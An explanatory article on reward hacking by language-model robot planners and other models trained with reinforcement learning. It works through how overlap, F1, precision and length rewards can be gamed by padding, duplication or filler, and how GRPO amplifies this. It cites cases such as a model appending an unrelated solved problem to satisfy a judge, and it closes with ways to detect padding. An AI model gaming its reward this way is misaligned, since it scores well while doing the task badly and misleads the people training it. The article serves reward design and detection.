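# Reward hacking through token overlap: how matching and length-sensitive rewards let language-model planners score well while planning badly

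## What a planner is trained on and what its reward measures

Embodied task planning means turning an instruction in ordinary language into a list of actions that a real or simulated robot can carry out. Many researchers now use language models for this, or vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. *RoboAgent* (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) describes a common division of labour in which a high-level planner breaks the instruction into steps and a separate low-level executor works out the robot's movements. The planner deals only in whole actions such as "find an apple" or "open the fridge". One simple way to train it is to reward it for how much its plan shares with a reference plan that an expert or a stronger model wrote for the same task. A planner can sometimes raise this overlap reward by writing more instead of planning better.

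*RoboGPT-R1* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a reference plan to pick up an apple and put it on the table. If the reward is plain string matching or a similar accuracy count, the planner can score higher just by generating more actions, because some subsequences of a long list are likely to overlap with the reference. According to the paper, this leads the model into "overly long yet logically incorrect reasoning chains" and masks its real deficiencies in ordering and coherence.

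That is three claims: more actions earn more reward, the reasoning becomes long and illogical, and the score doesn't reveal bad ordering. Liu and colleagues make all three in their introduction, without giving measurements there. Later sections test the first claim with arithmetic, the growth in reasoning with length records from a training run, and the third claim with plans that score well and then fail.

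The introduction gives no formula for the naive reward, so this example uses the simplest one that fits the description, the share of reference actions that appear anywhere in the output. Suppose the reference has four actions: find an apple, pick up the apple, find a table, put down the object. A planner that writes only "find a table, put down the object" scores 2 out of 4. If it then adds "pick up the apple, find an apple, open the fridge, close the fridge", it scores 4 out of 4. A robot following this plan would have nothing to put down at the table, would reach for the apple before finding it, and would end up at the fridge empty-handed. The two fridge actions don't change the score.

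### What the planner writes, and three ways to measure its length

A planner's response contains much more than the action list. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the model describe what is in view, reflect on past actions, reason about the goal, write a plan in plain language and then convert it into an executable plan. *Reinforced Reasoning for Embodied Planning* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) and the later *RoboGPT-R1* put this into four labelled fields. Only the last field holds the actions, each with an identification number and a name.

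An overlap reward compares that last field with the reference. This reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning text is sound, although a separate format reward may check that the text is there. The apple argument therefore needs another step to explain how a reward for long action lists leads to long reasoning.

A planner's output has three lengths that can change separately. The action list is measured in actions. The reasoning text is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The whole response, which includes the reasoning, actions, scene description and formatting, is also measured in tokens. RoboGPT-R1 allows 3,072 tokens per response, and an extra action takes up perhaps twenty of them, so a planner could double a short action list while barely changing the response length. Wu and colleagues plot response length during training, along with a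 "total length" that adds the prompt, but neither curve shows the number of actions.

They also found that their planner's reasoning did not get longer after reinforcement learning. When they first trained the model on mathematics to encourage long answers, its reasoning got shorter again during training on planning. This is evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning makes planners wordy. It does not test the apple claim, because their reward stopped counting at the first wrong action.

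### The benchmark

Most of the success rates below come from EmbodiedBench, a set of 1,128 test tasks in four simulated environments. Two of its suites test high-level planning. EB-ALFRED takes household tasks from the ALFRED dataset and runs them in the AI2-THOR simulator, with eight kinds of skill and between 171 and 298 possible actions, depending on the scene. EB-Habitat uses the Habitat 2.0 simulator and has 70 skills. Its robot can navigate only to furniture and containers, so it often has to search for objects. Each suite has 300 tasks in six subsets of 50: basic tasks, common sense, complex instructions, spatial awareness, visual appearance and long-horizon tasks. The success rate is the share of tasks whose goal conditions hold in the simulator at the end.

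A planner gets at most 30 environment steps per task in these suites, and when a plan fails it can plan again from the current state. Superfluous actions therefore use up these steps at test time, even where the training reward doesn't penalize them. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) still uses the benchmark, reporting success on the same six subsets of EB-ALFRED, as judged by the environment's own check.

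### Imitation first, then reinforcement

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability the model assigns to each token in a set of finished responses. Wu and colleagues collected 4,245 responses from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and minimised the average of −log π(response | prompt), where π is the probability assigned by the model being trained. This teaches the planner the format and a good deal of common sense about kitchens, but it doesn't score the plans the planner generates itself.

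Reinforcement learning supplies that grade. The model writes several responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a single formula, in which a coefficient sets how strongly training pushes each token's probability up or down. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative.

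Wu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning alone, reinforcement learning alone, and both in sequence, and found that the two stages had different effects. On EB-ALFRED, the model succeeded on 1.67% of tasks before this training. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised that to 21%, reinforcement learning alone to 9.3%, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning to 35.6%. On EB-Habitat, which supplied no training data, supervised fine-tuning alone barely changed the success rate (12.3%, against 12.67% before), while both stages together raised it to 20%.

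Both planner teams used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The older method, PPO, trains a second model of comparable size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them, and converts each reward r_i into an advantage A_i:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

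Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes every token of response i more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if A_i is negative. Two other terms limit how much the model can change in one update and how far it can drift from an earlier copy of itself.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make the size of a lead matter little. RoboGPT-R1 samples five responses per prompt. If four of them score 0.50 and the fifth scores 0.51, the fifth gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5 each. The advantages would be the same if the fifth scored a perfect 1.00. A padded plan that picks up one stray match can therefore get the same advantage as a flawless plan among mediocre ones, provided the other responses in its group are tied.

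Every token in a response also gets the same advantage, including those in the reasoning text. This is the most plausible connection between the two halves of the apple argument. If long action lists tend to follow long reasoning, rewarding long lists will also reinforce long reasoning. Whether they do has to be measured, since it does not follow from the formula.

Responses can also grow for a reason unrelated to the reward function, so a rising response-length curve doesn't by itself show that an overlap reward is responsible. In its original form, GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the Liu and Chen of RoboGPT-R1) points out that this penalises long wrong answers less per token. For example, an advantage of −1 is −0.01 per token over 100 tokens, but only −0.001 over 1,000. The model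 therefore drifts towards longer wrong answers, while among correct answers the division favours short ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) agrees that this happens but describes the effect in GRPO as not very significant, since positive and negative samples roughly balance, and finds it more pronounced in a related method, GSPO. Neither planner paper includes the division in its printed objective, so it is unclear whether their code applied it.

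### Why anyone matches against a reference

Wu and colleagues define their objective by the result of running the plan. The reward is 1 if every goal condition holds at the end and 0 otherwise, and the aim is to maximise its expected value. But they train the planner on recorded executions from ALFRED. They cut a recording of k actions into k prompts that each ask for the remaining actions, and score the planner's answer against the recording. They say they avoided running plans in the simulator during training because of training efficiency and system complexity.

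Their own figures give a rough idea of how long it would take to run every training response in a simulator. Evaluating one model on both suites took about 18 hours, or 108 seconds for each of the 600 tasks. One pass over their 43,898 training prompts, with eight responses per prompt, produces about 351,000 responses. Running these one after another at the same pace would take more than 10,000 hours, whereas the actual training pass took about 40. This overstates the problem, since simulators can run in parallel and many of the prompts start partway through a task, but the gap is more than 200 to one. Episodes are still slow with newer models. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that two current models took 197.5 and 433.8 seconds on the same simulated household task, though these times cover the whole run and not just the simulator.

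Success is also a sparse signal. If all eight responses fail, they all score 0, every advantage is 0, and the planner learns nothing from that prompt. This would happen to about 87% of groups at the untrained model's success rate of 1.67%, and to about 15% at the 21% that supervised fine-tuning reached. These estimates treat all tasks as equally hard. Real successes cluster on easy tasks, so the true shares are higher. Sparsity is therefore a strong reason to give partial credit at the start of training, but a weaker one once supervised fine-tuning has raised the success rate. Xu and colleagues see the same difficulty in tasks where the robot must search, because rewards are rare during the search.

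Finally, many tasks have no single right answer. Wu and colleagues contrast planning with mathematics because several action sequences can reach the same goal, so a designer cannot simply check the output against an answer key. Partial credit for resembling a known good plan is a compromise, but it can penalize valid plans that differ from the reference. For example, one EB-ALFRED task is to put two spray bottles in a cabinet. If the reference fetches the left bottle first, a plan that fetches the right one first can lose credit.

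### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward stands in for what the designer wants. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r\*(x, y) for the true objective and r̃(x, y) for the proxy, where x is the prompt and y the output, and define the proxy gap as r\* − r̃. The proxy is misspecified when it does not preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs. For a planner, r\* is success in the environment and r̃ is the overlap with the reference. The jumbled apple plan has r̃ = 1 and r\* = 0, while a sensible plan that differs from the reference can have r̃ near 0 and r\* = 1.

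Reward hacking occurs when training exploits such a gap, though definitions differ in how much damage they require. Wang and colleagues credit Skalse and colleagues with a strict version, in which optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward. A looser version covers any rise in the proxy that does not serve the designer's aim. The difference matters for padding, meaning added output that raises the reward without improving the plan. A planner that puts the apple on the table and then takes extra steps that happen to earn matches has still succeeded, so the strict definition does not yet count this as reward hacking. The looser definition is more useful here, because a designer wants to know about padding before the success rate falls. Wang and colleagues list verbosity among the surface traits that a model can amplify for a higher score without doing the task any better.

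Some planners need longer plans, though. Yang and colleagues classified the errors in 60 failed EB-ALFRED episodes from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Missing steps made up 23% of the errors, more than any other kind of planning error. A reward that favours more actions may help a planner that leaves out steps. Telling whether the added actions are needed steps or padding requires measuring the success rate alongside the reward.

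## How to calculate what extra output earns

A designer can do part of this work before training starts by calculating how one more action changes the overlap reward. This requires only the reward formula and a guess at how likely the added action is to match.

### The one-more-action test

Suppose a planner has written M actions, the reference has N, and c of them match. Order doesn't count for now, and each reference action can match only once. Write the reward as R(c, M), leaving out N because the planner can't change the reference. Now add one action that matches with probability q. If it matches, the reward becomes R(c + 1, M + 1). If it doesn't, the reward becomes R(c, M + 1). The expected gain is

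q · R(c + 1, M + 1) + (1 − q) · R(c, M + 1) − R(c, M)

Setting this to zero and solving for q gives the break-even probability. An action raises the expected reward if its probability of matching is above this value and lowers it if below.

The simplest reward to test is the number of matched actions, c. Recall, c/N, is the share of the reference's N actions that the planner matched, and precision, c/M, is the share of the output's M actions that matched. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2c/(M + N).

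| Reward | Formula | Expected gain from one more action | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | c | q | 0 |
| Recall | c/N | q/N | 0 |
| Precision | c/M | (q − precision)/(M + 1) | current precision |
| F1 | 2c/(M + N) | (2q − F1)/(M + N + 1) | half the current F1 |

Count and recall never fall when the planner adds an action, because a match raises c and a miss changes neither c nor N. This holds for every plan, not only on average, so neither reward gives the planner an incentive to stop adding actions.

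Precision has the opposite fault, because a planner raises its expected score by deleting any action it is less sure of than the rest. A plan containing only "find an apple" scores a perfect 1.

For F1, the expected score after the addition is 2(c + q)/(M + N + 1). This is higher than 2c/(M + N) when (c + q)(M + N) > c(M + N + 1), which simplifies to q > c/(M + N), or half the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) similarly proves that a program that assigns labels gets the best F1 by including each label whose probability is at least half of the best achievable F1. F1 never exceeds 1, so the threshold never exceeds 0.5, and there is usually a range of probabilities below 0.5 where adding an action raises the expected score even though the action is more likely wrong than right. At an F1 of 0.5, for example, the threshold is 0.25,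 so adding an action with a 30% chance of matching raises the expected score.

The threshold also depends on the rest of the output. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a label with a probability of 0.1. This label is worth including if it is the most likely one in its batch, but not in a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, because F1 there is close to 2/3 and the threshold is close to 1/3.

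The apple plan from the previous section shows how much F1 helps. The two-action plan "find a table, put down the object" has two matches against a reference of four, so its F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. Adding "pick up the apple, find an apple" raises F1 to 1, even though the order makes no sense. Adding the two fridge actions then lowers it to 8/10, or 0.80. F1 penalizes the fridge actions, which recall does not, but the disordered six-action plan still scores higher than the two-action plan.

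The rule that each reference action matches only once also prevents a planner from collecting ten matches by writing "find an apple" ten times. Repetition is a risk even under F1. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques under an F1-based reward learned to repeat identical ones.

### Weak planners gain most

The incentive to pad is strongest early in training, when F1 is low, because an extra action changes F1 by an average of (2q − F1)/(M + N + 1). For example, a plan and its reference might each have four actions (M = N = 4), and an extra action might have a 20% chance of matching (q = 0.2). If the plan has one match, its F1 is 0.25 and the extra action raises it by 0.017 on average. With two matches, F1 is 0.50 and the extra action lowers it by an average of 0.011. With three, the average drop is 0.039.

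Liu and colleagues report that RoboGPT-R1's accuracy reward rose from 0.30 to 0.80 during reinforcement learning. That reward was an ordered form of recall, not F1, but as an illustration, an F1 reward with the same values would raise the break-even from 0.15 to 0.40. A planner that improves may also get better at choosing its extra actions, which raises q along with the break-even. Once a plan matches the whole reference, q is 0 and any further action lowers F1.

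Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Plan Before Search*, where they train a search agent with GRPO and score its answer by F1 over the tokens it shares with the correct answer. They prefer F1 to exact match because partial credit is more informative early in training. That is a good reason, but early training is also when F1 does least to discourage extra tokens.

### Testing the whole reward

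Few planners train on overlap alone, so the test has to cover every part of the total reward. RoboGPT-R1's reward is 0.2 times a format reward plus 0.8 times an accuracy reward. The format reward includes the share of steps that are well-formed and the share whose number and name agree with the list of possible actions. If both shares are already 1, adding a well-formed action from the list leaves them at 1. If the accuracy reward were plain recall with four reference actions, an extra action with a 20% chance of matching would therefore add 0.8 × 0.2/4 = 0.04 to the total on average, without lowering the format reward.

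The format reward may fail to penalise invented actions. Liu and colleagues want it to penalise them, but their printed formula compares names only for steps whose numbers are on the list. The formula skips any step with a made-up number, so that step doesn't lower the format reward.

The same procedure works on formulas that aren't in the table. The Jaccard index, for example, divides the matches by the number of distinct actions in the two plans together, c/(M + N − c). Its break-even is c/(M + N + 1), just below that of F1, so switching from F1 to Jaccard makes padding very slightly easier.

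Rewards with thresholds need testing at several points. Besides the answer score, Qian and colleagues reward agreement between each planned sub-question and the reasoning that follows it, measured by average F1. This reward jumps to 1 once the average passes 0.25, so one more shared word can add about 0.75 just below the threshold but adds nothing above it.

### Guessing from twenty actions

The break-even rule has an awkward consequence for a planner that picks actions at random. Suppose it picks M distinct actions from 20 possible ones, 4 of which are in the reference. Each pick has a 20% chance of being right, so the list contains M/5 matches on average.

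| Actions written | Expected matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The planner gets a perfect recall score by listing every possible action. Precision stays the same because the twentieth guess is as likely to be right as the first. F1 keeps rising, though more slowly, because precision, one of its two components, never exceeds 0.17 and each guess is worth 0.20.

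Lipton and colleagues proved the general result that a classifier that can't tell examples apart maximises expected F1 by marking every example positive, however rare the positives are. They had in mind the tagging of medical articles with 26,853 subject terms, where a program with no useful information about a rare term would score best by applying it very often, which they call far from desirable.

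Real action lists have more than 20 entries, and the extra length changes the F1 gain from padding far more than the recall gain. EB-ALFRED offers at least 171 actions. If the reference contains four of them, four blind guesses have an expected F1 of 0.023, and listing all 171 raises it only to 0.046, while recall still rises from 0.023 to 1. But a trained planner doesn't guess blindly. If it can use the instruction to narrow the list to about 20 plausible actions, the table above applies again, and padding raises F1 as well.

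### What GRPO does with a small gain

Even these small gains can produce large advantages, because GRPO compares each response only with the others in its group. Suppose the reward is recall, the reference has four actions, and the model samples four plans. Three of them match two actions each, and the fourth matches three because it includes an extra action that happens to be in the reference. The rewards are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.5625 and a standard deviation of 0.108. The advantages are therefore −0.58 for each of the three shorter plans and +1.73 for the padded one. GRPO then raises the probability of every token in the padded plan, including any other padding it contains.

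This calculation uses the population standard deviation, as does *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size and gives −0.5 and +1.5.

When one of G responses scores highest and the rest tie, its advantage is √(G − 1) however large its lead, as in the five-response example in the previous section.

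*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in models that recommend films, where the reward for a film is the share of Reddit users who suggested it. If 40 people replied, a film named by one of them can get the same advantage as a film named by all 40. Recall has the same property, since its smallest step is 1/N, where N is the number of reference actions. With four reference actions, one stray match can count for four times what its share of the reward justifies.

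The practical harm is less clear. Li and colleagues saw one model diverge under such averaged rewards after about 850 steps, but another model, trained with a control on list length, did as well under them as under their preferred reward. They describe the amplification as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

Each padded plan gets the strongest push when padding is rare. If two of the four plans pad successfully, each gets +1. If three do, each gets +0.58 and the one short plan gets −1.73. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says the formula "shouts loudest" for nearly unanimous groups, which is true of the individual advantage but not of the group's total effect. Bay and Yearick show that when rewards take two values, the total update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the group size and k is the number of responses with the higher reward. In a group of eight, a 7–1 split gives 0.33 and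 an even split gives 0.50. The division raises the relative weight of lopsided groups. A 7–1 split has 66% of the weight of an even one, and would have 44% without the division.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation. The padded plan then gets an advantage of +0.19, while a perfect plan among three complete failures gets +0.75, so the advantages are again in proportion to the gains. Training still reinforces padding, because the padded plan has the highest reward in its group and therefore a positive advantage.

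Dividing by the spread can even discourage padding when the reward is F1. Suppose four plans each have two matches out of four actions, giving each an F1 of 0.50. Adding one action to one of them raises its F1 to 0.67 if the action matches and lowers it to 0.44 if it misses. The possible gain is three times the possible loss, so the break-even is 0.25. After the division, a match gives the padded plan +1.73 and a miss gives it −1.73, so padding helps on average only if q is above 0.5. This is an extreme case, and the break-even moves back towards 0.25 when the other plans differ among themselves. The division does not discourage padding in this way when the reward is recall, because a miss leaves the padded plan tied with the rest and is not penalised.

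Chance accounts for much of the update from any one group of responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that grows as reward variance shrinks, so prompts whose responses get nearly the same score give the least reliable updates. The effects of chance average out over many prompts, but the advantage of padding remains because, under recall, a padded plan never scores lower than its shorter version and can score higher.

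*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) points out that the signal disappears when every response in a group reaches the maximum reward, just as it does when they all fail. So once all of a planner's plans contain the whole reference, a recall reward won't train the planner to remove padding. A four-action plan without padding and a padded list of 20 actions both score 1, and neither gets an advantage over the other.

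### Whether training finds the exploit

The arithmetic shows whether the reward favors extra output, but not whether a particular run will end up producing it, or whether an added action is a needed step that the planner used to leave out.

Output limits can stop a planner from listing every available action. At about 20 tokens per action, listing all 171 actions of an EB-ALFRED scene takes some 3,400 tokens, more than the 3,072 that RoboGPT-R1 allows for a whole response. But if the reasoning and the other fields take 500 tokens, there is still room for about 128 actions, and even blind guessing would then reach an expected recall of 0.75. An explicit length penalty can prevent this, but it has drawbacks.

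Supervised training before reinforcement learning makes long lists unlikely, because the planner has learned from plans of normal length and reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model samples. Liu and colleagues make this point about correct answers in mathematics, and it also applies to exploits. But a planner whose plans vary by an action or two already produces some that are slightly too long, and if those score better, the typical length can gradually increase. RoboGPT-R1 samples five responses to each of 512 prompts per step for 80 steps, or about 205,000 responses. If only one in a thousand contained an extra action that happened to raise its score, GRPO would still reinforce padding about 200 times.

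The penalty for drifting from the starting model also limits padding, by an amount that depends on its strength, β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best balances reward against drift. This optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. RoboGPT-R1 uses a β of 0.01. One more match out of four, at a weight of 0.8, adds 0.2 to the reward, which multiplies a response's relative probability by exp(0.2/0.01), or about 485 million. With a β of 0.1, the factor is only 7.4. If training reached the optimal policy, a penalty as weak as RoboGPT-R1's would hardly limit padding. But the formula assumes plain rewards instead of GRPO's rescaled advantages, and a run of 80 small steps may stop long before reaching that policy, so the factor indicates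 how weak the penalty is, not how much a planner will pad.

Supervised training before RL can also introduce the exploit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports GRPO runs with an imperfect verifier, starting from supervised models that already produced many wrong answers the verifier accepted. Each run sampled just 320 responses. With one of the two starting models, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. Before GRPO began, 56.2% of the accepted answers were wrong, so how quickly correctness fell doesn't indicate how long a planner that rarely pads would take to discover padding.

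## How to recognise padding during training

The reward curve rises both when plans improve and when padding works, so a designer needs to log other quantities beside it to tell whether a planner has begun to pad.

| Quantity to log | Change that suggests padding |
|---|---|
| Number of actions divided by the number in the reference | Climbs above its value before training and keeps climbing past 1 |
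| Recall and precision, as separate curves | Recall rises while precision falls |
| Share of actions that repeat an earlier one, and filler such as blank lines | Rises |
| Success rate on a fixed set of tasks, measured without the reference plan | Stays flat or falls while the reward rises |

Each of these changes can also happen without padding. Plans may get longer because the planner has stopped leaving out needed steps. Some repetition is necessary, since a robot that puts two spray bottles in a cabinet may have to go to the cabinet twice. The number of repeats in the reference plan is therefore a better baseline than zero.

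### Length, recall and precision

Language models can write overlong plans before any reinforcement learning. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model plan 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and goals, and compared its plans with reference lists of subgoals that people had written. The model's plans averaged 8.0 subgoals, against about 3.6 in the reference lists. They covered 54.8% of the reference subgoals, and an average of 5.3 subgoals per plan matched none of them.

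Coverage here means the share of reference subgoals that the plan matches in order, so it is a form of recall. Deleting all 5.3 unmatched subgoals would have left it at 54.8%. Padding does lower precision, the share of the plan's subgoals that match. The averages imply that about 2.7 of the 8.0 subgoals matched something, a precision of roughly 34%. If each reference subgoal could match only once, precision would be nearer 25%, because 54.8% of 3.6 reference subgoals is about two.

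The matching rule has a similar weakness within each subgoal. A planner's subgoal counts as a match if it contains at least half of the content words in the reference subgoal, and the rule doesn't penalise extra words. A long subgoal that mentions a key, a door and a goal could match a reference subgoal about any of them. With rules like this, it makes sense to log words per item as well as the number of items.

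Subgoals that lower precision may still be useful. Many of the model's subgoals were finer movements, such as turning left to face a wall, where the reference would have only "go to the key". But they caused trouble when Hounwanou and colleagues used the planner to guide a reinforcement-learning agent. The program that checked for completed subgoals looked for phrases such as "pick up" and "unlock the door". In three runs it never registered a subgoal as done, so the agent stayed on the first one throughout. The cause was a mismatch in wording, which a length count would not have revealed.

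The audit took place before any reinforcement learning, so the long plans it found are not a case of reward hacking. They show why a designer should record all these quantities before the first training step, since a planner that writes eight subgoals at the end of training may have written eight at the start.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a team that did train on recall. Their model reads two answers to the same prompt, writes critiques of them and picks the better answer. The team wanted to reward critiques that resembled a human's, so they first tested several similarity measures on 49 examples they had labelled by hand. With Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing all the critiques, recall agreed with the labels on 93.9% of the examples and F1 on 85.7%. But when they trained on recall, the model learned to write far too many critiques, and its benchmark results got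 worse while its training reward went up. The paper gives no figures for either change. Recall had been the most accurate measure in the initial test, but the model wrote those critiques before it had any incentive to exploit recall, and the accuracy did not last under training.

### Why dividing by the number of steps can backfire

Precision falls when a planner adds wrong actions, but a planner can also raise it by adding actions that are almost certain to count as right. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, ran into this with a seven-billion-parameter model that they trained to solve mathematics problems. A second model judged every step of each solution and then the solution as a whole. One of their rewards was

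0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

where n is the number of steps, k is the number that the judge marked correct, and y is 1 if the judge accepted the solution and 0 if it didn't.

The fraction k/n is the precision of the steps, and a step that merely restates the problem is almost certain to count as right. If w steps are wrong, k/n equals 1 − w/n, which grows with n. Suppose a solution has ten steps, two of them wrong, so k/n is 0.8. If the model splits its correct steps until there are 20 in total, with the same two mistakes, k/n becomes 0.9 and the reward rises by 0.04. The mathematics hasn't improved. (A solution without mistakes already has k/n = 1 and gains nothing from splitting.)

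Rahman and colleagues saw the average number of solution steps and the training reward rise together. They print two of the model's solutions to the same problem about number bases, one with 19 steps from training step 80 and one with 39 steps from training step 270. The later solution takes nine steps to write two numbers in base ten, which the earlier one did in two. Both reach the correct answer, 70, so checking the answer would not have revealed the padding on this problem. Across their test problems, though, this reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four ways they tried to use the judge.

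Another of their rewards had the opposite effect. It gave each step +1/K if correct and −1/K if wrong, where K is the number of steps in that solution. It then compared each step's reward with those of all the other steps in the group of solutions. The model learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

For example, suppose one fully correct solution has a single step and another has four. The single step gets a reward of 1, and the other four get 0.25 each. The mean over the five steps is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the normalised reward is +2 for the single step and −0.5 for each of the four. The reward therefore discourages every step of a correct four-step solution. The judge added to the problem because, although it still divided the single block into several parts, it typically marked the first part correct, which was enough for a positive score.

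Both exploits come from dividing by the step count. In k/n, the count divides the mistakes, so writing more steps makes each mistake matter less. In 1/K, the count divides the credit for a correct step, so writing fewer steps makes each correct step worth more. An alert triggered only by growth in the number of items would not detect the second exploit, which in a planner would be a single line containing several actions.

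Removing the division doesn't always prevent padding. Rahman and colleagues also tried a method that ignored correct steps in failed solutions and wrong steps in successful ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this method also produced longer solutions, because the judge found few of the mistakes in long solutions.

### Duplicates and filler

After recall failed, the critique team switched to F1, which should discourage surplus critiques. But in long training runs, their model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long, the reward for critique quality rose, and the reward for picking the right answer fell.

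When F1 allows only one match per reference item, repeating a point adds no matches and lowers precision. But the team compared the critiques with a language model, which doesn't necessarily enforce that rule. Suppose the human made two points and the model makes one of them, plus one wrong point. Its F1 is 0.5. If it writes the right point three times and every copy counts as a match, precision rises to 3/4 while recall stays at 1/2, so F1 rises to 0.6. With one match per item, F1 would fall to 0.33. The team gave the quality reward only when F1 was above 0.5, so in this example the copies would have earned it.

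This mechanism is possible, but the team did not demonstrate it. They also used a second model to predict the quality reward for examples without human critiques, and the repetition may have exploited that model instead. To address the repetition, they instructed the comparison model to check first whether the same argument appeared several times. For a planner with a fixed list of actions, a program can count exact duplicates without a language model.

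The case is also a good reason to log each part of a reward separately. The critique model got 0 for picking the wrong answer, 1 for picking the right one, and a bonus of up to 1 if its critiques were also good. With a bonus of 1, a model that picks correctly 80% of the time and earns the bonus on half of its correct picks averages 1.20. If its accuracy falls to 70% but it earns the bonus on 90% of its correct picks, its average rises to 1.33, even though it has become worse at its main task.

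Filler is easier to produce than duplicates when a reward depends directly on length. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small vision-language models to answer questions about charts. To get the models to explain their reasoning, they gave one point for a response of 150 to 400 tokens, the same as for a correct answer. In some runs, the model padded its response with newline characters or repeated a redundant step. This usually happened early in training and could cause a collapse from which the model never recovered.

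Sinha and colleagues added a lower reward stage, so that a response earned 0.5 from 100 tokens and the full point only above 150. This gave a model that wrote short answers a reason to lengthen them gradually. They also gave a reward of 0 to responses with more than five newlines in a row. That check catches blank lines but not repeated steps, so you would still need to count duplicates. They don't report how often filler appeared before and after the two changes, or which change helped more.

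The critique model began repeating itself late in training, while the chart models usually went wrong near the start. A designer who inspects outputs only once, at the start or end of the run, could miss one of these failures.

### An independent measure of success

Counting items and duplicates detects known kinds of padding. To detect other kinds, a designer needs a measure of success that doesn't use the training reward.

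In *ScalePRM*, Rahman and colleagues rewarded only the judge's verdict on the whole solution and set no rules about format. The model learned to attempt the problem and then append a different one that it could solve. For example, when asked how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop, it answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a matrix by a number. The judge gave this response the full reward of 1. With two of the three judges tested, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. With the third, training looked normal until about step 400 and then collapsed. The team stopped this by requiring exactly one answer and nothing after it.

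A fall from normal accuracy to nearly zero is easy to see. For less obvious cases, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, give a precise test. They didn't train anything. A fixed robot model proposed N short sequences of movements, a simulator scored them, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. The researchers deliberately put errors into this simulator, then scored the chosen sequence again in an accurate one. The average score from the faulty simulator is the proxy reward, P, and the average score of the same choices in the accurate simulator is the clean reward, G. The clearest evidence of reward hacking is that, when N increases from N₁ to N₂,

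P(N₂) > P(N₁) and G(N₂) ≤ G(N₁)

In one task the robot had to place a frying pan, and the faulty simulator's object positions were off by about 10 centimetres. When N went from 5 to 75, the proxy reward rose from 0.119 to 0.196 and the clean reward fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014. The robot completed the task safely in 10% of episodes at N = 5 and in none at N = 75. This difference is one episode in ten, so the two rewards are better evidence than the completion rate. When an accurate simulator was used to choose among the proposals, safe completion reached 100%, so the proposals included good movements.

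Khattar and colleagues picked out this task because it showed the effect strongly. Across all 60 test cases and all three kinds of error, however, safe completion rose from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75. With an accurate simulator, it rose to 49.8%. An average can keep improving while some tasks get worse, so it helps to plot success separately for each type of task.

The same test works during training, with training steps in place of N. If a planner's overlap reward is higher at step 60 than at step 30 but its success rate is not, the reward has stopped tracking success. The success rate must come from running the plans or from another check that does not use the reference.

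This takes much less time than using a simulator for every training response. Running 50 tasks after every ten steps of an 80-step run takes 400 episodes, or about 12 hours at the 108 seconds per task that Wu and colleagues needed for evaluation. The drawback is that the results are noisy. With 50 tasks and a true success rate of 30%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so a five-point change could easily be chance. It helps to use the same tasks each time and to look for a trend over several measurements.

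A designer can also run the original version of the test before training, by sampling many plans per task from the starting planner, choosing the one with the highest overlap reward, and running that plan. If the reward of the chosen plans rises with the number of samples but their success rate doesn't, training on that reward is likely to go wrong too. The test can find only exploits that the starting planner already produces, so passing it is weaker evidence than failing it.

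### When the optimiser makes responses longer

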